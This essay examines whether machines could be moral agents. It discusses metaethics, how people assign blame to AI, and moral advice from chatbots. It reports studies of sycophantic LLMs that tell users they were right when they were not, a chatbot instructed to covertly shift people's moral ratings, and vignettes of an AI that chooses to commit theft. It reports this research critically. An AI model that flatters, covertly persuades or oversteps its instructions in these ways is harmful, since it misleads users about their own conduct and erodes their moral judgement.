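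A machine that met only Frank and Klincewicz's standard would not be a moral agent, because it would not have to care about its own judgements. The attendant does care, at least in the sense that judging an act wrong counts against doing it, so it could satisfy an internalist. It could also satisfy a non-cognitivist, if attitudes such as disapproval are defined by their causal role.

### Lu's four groups of questions

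Lu considers machines that can work out, act on and revise their own moral principles. If such machines existed, philosophers could ask about the machines' moral views as well as ours, and the machines could ask about both. Lu uses these combinations to divide metaethics into four groups of questions. The table gives an example from each group.

| | About human ethics | About the machine's ethics |
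|---|---|---|
| From the human side | Are there moral facts, and how could people know them? | When a machine says that genocide is wrong, is it expressing a belief, an attitude or something else? |
| From the machine's side | Why do people so often break the principles they profess? | If a machine's values depend on how it was trained, can it think they are correct? |

The top left group contains the traditional questions of metaethics. To illustrate the group below it, Lu imagines a machine puzzled by a woman who says that moral rules have no exceptions but breaks them to avoid a disaster. The machine might conclude that she is lying, that she can't live up to her principles, or that she doesn't think morality is a matter of fact. Most people would find her easier to understand than the machine does.

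Lu argues that existing theories may not fit a machine's ethics. Non-cognitivists analyse moral judgements as expressions of emotions or desires, and cognitivists usually analyse them as beliefs, but a capable machine might have none of these in the human sense. This is a problem if the machine reasons about ethics very differently from humans. It is less of a problem for the attendant, because we assume it has the capacities behind human moral judgement. If Nora's judgement that she should have stopped is a belief, then the attendant's equivalent judgement is also a belief.

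Lu also says that what counts as "natural" may differ between people and machines. Empathy is natural in people because it has a basis in their brains, whereas the basic entities for an AI are things like data structures and algorithms. But people and machines are part of the same world, so a machine could study human suffering as a natural fact without suffering, much as people study how bats navigate by echo.

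His most worrying example is a superintelligent machine that concludes that all human moral claims are false or merely express attitudes. It might find this easy to accept, because it would have its own ethics for purposes such as cooperation. People who saw how well it made decisions might then lose confidence in their own morality. This would be another route to the nihilism that Beavers feared, one that depends on the machine's authority. People could examine any good arguments the machine gave, but without arguments that someone could follow, its success in running hospitals or railways would be poor evidence about whether moral facts exist.

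### What agreement and disagreement would show

Suppose the attendant and Nora discuss a thousand difficult cases and agree about almost all of them. Whether their agreement is evidence that they are right depends on what moral judgements are.

Moral realists think there are moral facts independent of what anyone believes. On this view, agreement can be evidence that a judgement is right, as it can be with witnesses. Suppose Nora and the attendant each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). So when they agree, they are right in 64 cases out of 68, or about 94 per cent.

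If a machine and people disagree about a moral question, a moral realist will conclude that at least one side is wrong, but may not know which. Klincewicz and Frank compare the realist's ideal machine to a microscope that reveals moral facts people cannot see unaided. People can test a new microscope on things they already know about, and they could similarly test a moral machine on easy cases, such as torture for fun. But success on those would not prove the machine reliable when its answers were surprising. If its advice conflicted with ordinary moral norms, people might have no obvious way to decide which to follow.

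Beavers later planned to explore a "Machine Command Theory of Ethics", according to the Center for Philosophy of Science's *Anthony Beavers*. The theory is partly analogous to the view that morality consists of God's commands, so a version of Plato's question about the gods would apply to it. Is an act right because the machine commands it, or does the machine command it because it is right? A realist has to choose the second answer, and then needs a reason to think that the machine knows what is right.

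Relativists think that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a framework, such as a culture's values. On this view, agreement between Nora and the attendant would suggest that they share a framework, and if they disagreed, both could be right. Lu objects that relativists refuse to condemn other cultures because they themselves would probably have held the same views if they had grown up there, whereas nobody can imagine growing up as a superintelligent machine. But the thought that one would have held the same views is at most a reason to find relativism attractive, and a judgement can be true relative to a framework that nobody else can imagine.

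Lu's other objection, that relativism does not help anyone resolve a disagreement, is better. If a machine thought it right to redistribute everyone's wealth and most people thought it wrong, a relativist could say that each side was right by its own standards, but the two sides would still have to decide whether to do it. Lu says they would need a further rule, such as giving priority to human consent, and that this rule would presuppose a non-relative standard. But they might not need such a rule if each side had its own reasons to accept a compromise.

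If expressivism, the main form of non-cognitivism, is right, Nora and the attendant agree when they have the same attitudes, as two people do when they both want to go to the sea. Their agreement may help them live together, but it is not evidence of a fact about what is right. Klincewicz and Frank compare an anti-realist's machine to an automated food critic, whose opinions may be sophisticated but are ultimately a matter of taste. They doubt that such a machine would be worth building. But a critic can point out something in a dish that you had missed, which may change your taste. A machine could likewise point out that a plan would humiliate someone, which would give a person who already disapproved of humiliation a reason to change her mind about the plan.

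Error theorists think moral judgements are false because they claim to describe objective moral facts, and no such facts exist. To them, Nora and the attendant agreeing would be like two people agreeing that witches exist. They would still need to explain why a machine had made the same mistake. If the attendant had copied Nora, that would explain it. But if a machine with no human teachers and a very different history arrived at the same detailed moral views, an error theorist could no longer explain those views by human evolution alone.

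Even then, realism would not be the only explanation for the agreement. Any beings that need one another's help have reasons to keep promises and punish cheats, so they may arrive at similar rules whether or not there are moral facts. Lu suggests that humans and machines might also converge because both test their principles for consistency and against counterexamples. Agreement would be stronger evidence for realism if it were on a principle that benefited neither humans nor machines and that consistency did not require, such as a duty to spare animals that could never help or harm them.

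Persistent moral disagreement between humans and machines would be some evidence against moral realism if both sides knew the same non-moral facts and neither had made a mistake in reasoning. Expressivists would expect such cases, because two sides can agree on the facts and still have different attitudes. A realist could reply that some moral facts are hard to discover, as some mathematical facts are. But mathematicians who disagree about a proof can usually find the disputed step and settle it. If humans and machines searched for a long time and found no such step, the realist's reply would become less convincing.

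### Why agreement with an LLM counts for little

The calculation about Nora and the attendant depends on their mistakes being independent. If the attendant always copied Nora's answer, their agreement would add no evidence, and they would be right 80 per cent of the time, the same as Nora alone. If it copied her nine times out of ten and otherwise judged independently, they would be right about 81 per cent of the time when they agreed, barely more than Nora alone.

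LLMs are closer to the second case than to independent witnesses. They are trained on an enormous record of human moral opinion, and then on people's ratings of their answers. If most of the writers thought slavery was acceptable, a model trained on their work would probably give the same answer, which would be no evidence that they were right. Klincewicz and Frank raise a similar problem for machines whose designers do not believe in moral facts. The designers have to give the machine some initial values, probably their own or those of their society, so it may only reinforce what people already think.

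The same applies to LLMs' statements about the nature of morality. Lu reports that most LLMs describe their view as a kind of pluralism, in which several universal moral values sometimes conflict and cannot be reduced to one. He attributes this to the principles their developers build in and to training that rewards them for pleasing users. Their agreement therefore gives pluralist philosophers little additional support.

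Disagreement might be more informative than agreement. If a model trained on human opinions and rewarded for pleasing people still rejected something that nearly everyone believed, it would be less likely to be copying, but its training could still be at fault, so people would have to look at its reasons. Suppose it gave the argument that someone who condemns cruelty to dogs but accepts the same treatment of pigs has not identified a difference that could justify this. She could check whether she had, and the answer would not depend on the model having learned to argue from people like her.

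## How machine moral agents would affect blame, trust and advice

Someone who checks a machine's argument for herself does not need to know whether the machine is a moral agent, but people often don't check. A man who asks a chatbot whether he owes his sister an apology may just accept the answer. A passenger whom the machine attendant has walked past will be angry with the attendant, with the railway or with nobody. Psychologists can find out how people treat machines they see as moral agents, but surveys can't establish how people ought to treat a machine that really is one.

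### The same choice by a person and a machine

In 2015 Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people to judge a human or a robot who could sacrifice one person to save four. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that far fewer participants thought the sacrifice wrong when the robot made it. Participants also blamed the human much more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot almost equally for either. In three later studies, described in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz found that people blamed robots more for doing nothing. People seemed to expect robots to choose the option that saved more lives.

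Many people would rather machines did not make such decisions at all. The first six of nine studies in Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* found this aversion in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants were averse partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind. The two findings are compatible, since someone can object to putting a robot in charge and still think that a robot in charge should save as many people as possible.

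Zhang and colleagues compared how people blame a railway worker and an AI program. In their first experiment, 195 undergraduates read the switch version of the trolley problem and rated blame out of 100. They blamed the program more than the worker (an average of 44 against 32), whether or not the trolley was diverted. The kind of agent accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in blame. In the second experiment, 194 students read the footbridge version. They gave more blame for pushing the man (53) than for doing nothing (38), and it made no difference whether the agent was the worker or the program.

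The extra blame for the program may not be stable. When 236 other students read both versions, the gap in the switch case shrank from 12 points to under 4, and the program received no more blame overall than the worker. In the switch case, these students blamed the worker more for diverting the trolley (48) than for leaving it alone (34), but gave the program 44 either way. This pattern resembles Malle's original result, though the difference in pattern was not statistically significant.

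The expectation that robots should save as many people as possible also seems to depend on who those people are. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, about a rescue in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent accident victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident.

### What a rating of moral agency measures

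In the first experiment in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025), 254 participants read about a car that another vehicle had knocked out of control. It would hit two pedestrians unless it swerved and hit one. The decision-maker was either an experienced driver or an autonomous system that drove equally well. Participants rated the decision-maker's moral agency on a five-point scale. The human driver averaged 3.37 and the system 3.01, a difference that accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings. Whether the decision-maker swerved had a much larger effect, accounting for about 22 per cent. Those who swerved averaged 3.77, and those who did not averaged 2.74.

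Participants probably gave higher ratings to decision-makers whose choice they approved of, since a driver's capacity for morality is unlikely to depend on which way he turned the wheel. If so, the scale partly measures approval, and a machine could raise its score by making popular decisions without becoming any more of a moral agent.

In Dong and colleagues' second experiment, with 269 participants, the only way to save the two pedestrians was to drive off a cliff and kill the driver. Participants rated Mr Y 4.34 for doing this and the system 3.30. But the two did not really make the same choice, because Mr Y gave up his own life and the system gave up someone else's.

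People can also blame a machine without thinking it has much of a mind. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI. Over a third put some of the fault on the AI. Yet two thirds of all participants rated the AI systems they used every day at zero for both pain and pleasure, and how much they blamed the AI was at most weakly related to how much of a mind they thought such systems had. But Shepherd's participants tended to hold a humanlike machine responsible only if it had conscious sensations. Perhaps people use a more demanding idea of responsibility when a question makes them think about consciousness.

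None of these studies could show whether a machine is a moral agent. Participants usually read a sentence or two about an imaginary machine and had to guess what it could do. Even if relational theorists are right that people confer moral agency on a being by including it in their practices, rating a program on a slider does not include it in them. Participants who give a rating do not expect the program to apologise, and they will not remember a week later that it let them down.

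### Whether blaming a machine excuses people

A user who thinks of an AI as the real decision-maker may feel less responsible for the result. *Rethinking personhood and agency*, published in January 2026, warns that people may rationalise harm by saying "the system decided". Experiments can test whether observers also hold the user less responsible.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had British and American participants read about a theft from bank accounts. In some versions a user told an AI to hack the accounts, and it did. In others the user asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack them. Other participants read the same stories with the roles of user and AI reversed. Participants rated blame for each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not force them to blame the other less.

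| Story | Blame for the one who gave the instruction | Blame for the one who hacked |
|---|---|---|
| A person tells an AI to hack | 87 | 47 |
| An AI tells a person to hack | 57 | 87 |
| A person tells an AI to make money | 50 | 74 |
| An AI tells a person to make money | 26 | 94 |

Participants always blamed a human more than an AI for the same contribution to a crime. An AI that followed a criminal order got about half as much blame as a person who followed one, perhaps because participants thought the person was freer to refuse. When the AI chose the crime, it got more blame than the user. That seems fair, since the user had asked for nothing illegal.

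Another experiment added the AI's developer to the story and said the company had either ignored worrying results from safety tests or never run the tests. Blame for the AI changed little, falling from 74 to 68 in the version where it chose the crime. Participants saw the developer as a major cause, and their blame for the user fell more than their blame for the AI. But every version of the story included an AI, so the experiment can't show whether people would have blamed the developer more if its product had been ordinary software.

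Liu and Li's November 2026 study, *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, suggests that people hold a human less responsible when an AI does more of the work. In the study, 300 adults read about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating facts. Participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at an average of 5.56 out of 7 when the AI had only searched documents. The average fell to 4.44 when the AI drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could revise, and to 3.87 when the AI did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors. Across the same three scenarios, the AI's average responsibility rating rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76.

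Some of that fall is reasonable. As Liu and Li point out, the reviewer also had less authority and fewer chances to intervene when the AI did more, and people are normally less responsible for what they could not easily prevent. But somebody decided to give the reviewer so small a role, and much of the missing responsibility might belong to the institution, which Liu and Li did not ask about.

Nguyen and colleagues tracked more directly how blame shifts. Their jurors first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault in law, and divided the fault again among the other three. Three jurors who had started with the same division reacted differently.

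| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division, all three jurors | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Second division, first juror | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Second division, second juror | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Second division, third juror | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror moved all the AI's fault to the company. The second divided it among the other parties roughly in proportion to their existing shares. The third more than doubled the victim's share and lowered the company's. Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 of the divisions of fault that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, and in 73 per cent of these the victim or the user took on some of the AI's share. In 27 per cent, the victim or user gained more than a proportional split would explain.

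The lower figure is better evidence of a mistake, since the second juror's method is a common way to divide the share of someone who can't pay. Even the third juror may have reconsidered the case. Still, the victim had done nothing new between the two divisions, and a larger share of fault would mean less compensation. Another juror gave an AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting a business's data and put no separate blame on the company behind it, which had not been "directly involved", although the researchers had written the case so that the company contributed to the loss.

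### Responsibility that stays with people

Radanliev (2026) argues in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* that responsibility belongs to the people who design an AI and delegate authority to it. He compares AI to artificial guardians in old stories, such as Talos, the bronze giant of Greek myth, and the Golem of Jewish folklore. For each one he asks what authority its makers gave it, how they could stop it and how it failed. He thinks the danger has always been that people hand over authority and then stop regarding the results as their own doing.

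Radanliev defines moral agency as the capacity for intentional action based on an understanding of norms and on accountability. He says artificial systems lack this capacity and only appear to pursue goals. That is a fair description of Talos, but it assumes, without showing, that the attendant lacks the capacity too. If all four premises of the argument from replication are true, the attendant does act intentionally and understand norms, so it could be a moral agent by Radanliev's definition.

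The Vatican reached a similar conclusion in its January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, *Antiqua et nova*. According to the note, only a human being is truly a moral agent, because only a human being can exercise freedom and follow conscience. It argues against measuring intelligence by the tasks a system can perform, on the grounds that human intelligence belongs to a whole person who has a body, lives among others and seeks the truth. It therefore concludes that people remain responsible for decisions they make with AI, and that someone should be accountable at every stage. A functionalist would reject the note's account of intelligence but could still accept its recommendations on accountability.

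The recommendation would be sensible even if the attendant were a moral agent. Suppose Nora had walked past the man having a stroke, at the end of a double shift that the railway had made her work. Nora is a moral agent and may be to blame for not checking on him, but the railway is also to blame for the shift. Nobody would think that the railway's responsibility disappears because it delegated the job to a moral agent.

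A machine and its makers can share responsibility because blame is not a fixed quantity. The attendant could be fully to blame for ignoring a man it knew was ill, and its makers fully to blame for releasing it after it had ignored ill people in tests. Compensation is different because the injured man should receive a fixed sum, which someone has to pay. American law already makes employers pay for their employees' faults while still treating the employees as responsible people. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer, and the court held the employer liable for the combined 64 per cent. A court could treat a railway and its attendant in the same way.

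White's comparison of engineers with parents suggests that the makers might bear less of the blame as the attendant matured, but the railway would still have to supervise it.

If the attendant is not a moral agent, it bears no blame, but the blame it would have borne doesn't necessarily pass to someone else. If its makers took every reasonable precaution, the injury could be an accident. The law can still make them pay. According to Nguyen and colleagues, European Union rules will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, so an injured person will not have to prove that the producer was careless.

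Nguyen and colleagues suggest that American courts should hold any company or user that shares the fault and used AI carelessly liable for all the compensation due to the victim. This would help when jurors shift blame to a user who has no money, but less when they shift it to the victim, because courts would still deduct the victim's share.

### When a chatbot changes someone's mind

People may be more cautious about taking moral advice from a machine than about blaming it. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (Kim and Ahn, 2026) cites research in which people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, especially when the advice was utilitarian. It distinguishes an adviser, which supports a person's reasoning, from a moral agent, which acts on its own judgement. Several recent experiments suggest that a chatbot can influence people's moral judgements without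 their noticing or despite a warning, so distrust may not protect them from bad advice.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who was bad at her job. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to lower high ratings and raise low ones, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. After discussion with the first chatbot, high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings, which came from only 26 participants, rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed with the second chatbot hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants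 had not noticed the persuasion.

One weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle, and people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again anyway. The comparison acts started near the middle, so their ratings had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation, but a chatbot that sometimes pushed people towards the extremes would have been a better test.

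Researchers have studied flattery in much larger experiments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 LLMs 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's members had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models told the writer otherwise in 51 per cent of cases. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

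The advice made a difference, but this experiment had no group that thought about the quarrel without a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot changing people's minds. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may explain its effect. Participants also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people and reaches the same conclusion.

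Telling people about the flattery did not solve the problem. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a quarrel. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.18 standard deviations. It had no reliable effect on how right they thought they were or on their willingness to make amends, though the results don't rule out a small benefit. A banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on anything, perhaps because people already knew.

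People can think worse of an adviser and still follow its advice. If that is generally true, convincing the public that chatbots are not moral agents would do little to reduce their influence. It would be better to build chatbots that ask about the other person's side of a quarrel.

### What deferring costs

Even perfect moral advice may have a drawback. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that someone who believes a moral claim only because another person told her so may know that it is true without understanding why. Her example is Eleanor, who gives up meat because a friend tells her that eating it is wrong. Hills thinks understanding matters because it helps people act well in new situations, justify what they do to others, and do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She concludes that people who can work out a moral question for themselves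 have strong reasons not to defer to someone else.

Suppose Nora finds that a colleague has been drinking on duty, and asks the attendant whether to report him. It says yes, and she does. If she has only deferred to it, she may not know what to do when another colleague comes to work exhausted. And if the first man asks why she reported him, she can only say that the attendant told her to. But suppose the attendant explains that the first man signals to drivers when the doors are clear, and that if he makes a mistake, a train could drag someone under it. Then she can see why she should report him, and that exhaustion might be just as dangerous. Hills has no objection to this kind of advice, because Nora is using it to make up her own mind.

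Some machine advice involves no moral deference. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that starts from its user's own principles. Someone who wants to protect the environment may not know which bin will get her cup recycled, so the software identifies the right one. Its advice has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". She relies on it for facts about rubbish collection, as she might rely on a map, and this doesn't reduce her moral understanding.

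The line is harder to draw when her principles conflict. A restaurant might serve humanely raised meat but pay its staff badly. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that the software could question the user about cases, work out rules that suit her, and later use them to advise her. If it then told her that animal welfare should come first tonight, she would be letting it weigh one moral reason against another. Even if the weights came from her own answers, she might not be able to explain or defend them.

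### Whether moral agency would make deference more reasonable

People should judge an adviser by how often it is right about the kind of question they are asking. Even if the attendant is a real moral agent, that alone is no reason to defer to it more than to a chatbot, because moral agents can give terrible advice. Nora was already a moral agent, or nearly one, at sixteen, when she thought strangers' troubles were none of her business. And Gudmunsen's moral decision machine, which copies people's past decisions, might give excellent advice even if he is right that it isn't a moral agent.

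Some of the capacities that make something a moral agent would also make its advice better. An adviser that responded to reasons would change its verdict if it learned that the user had started the quarrel, whereas the flattering chatbots in these experiments had instructions to treat the user as in the right. An adviser that cared about the other person in the quarrel would have a reason to mention them. A moral agent could also take responsibility for its advice, and if the advice did harm, it could apologise and help to put things right. People can therefore trust a moral agent in a way they can't trust a thermometer, which is only reliable or unreliable. But an adviser with its own aims may also have a motive to mislead the user.

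None of this would remove the drawback Hills describes. Eleanor's friend is a human being and a moral agent, but Eleanor still does not understand why eating meat is wrong, and she would lack that understanding whoever had told her. A friend who understood the reasons could explain them, and so could the attendant. But an explanation can help her even if its source understands nothing, since she could learn the same reasons from a book.

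Scale is another reason to be careful about deferring to machines. If Eleanor's friend is wrong, she misleads Eleanor and perhaps a few others, but if one model advises millions of people, the same mistake may affect them all. They will also be less likely to notice it, because everyone they ask has heard the same thing. This would be true whether or not the model was a moral agent.

Deferring is still sensible at times. If the attendant shouts to Nora to leave the man with the cut hand and run to the one who has stopped breathing, she should run and ask for its reasons afterwards. It also makes sense for someone in a bitter quarrel to rely on a person who is less involved, because anger and pride are likely to distort her own judgement. Unfortunately, that is also when flattery is most welcome, and the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments thought the flattering chatbot gave better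 answers.
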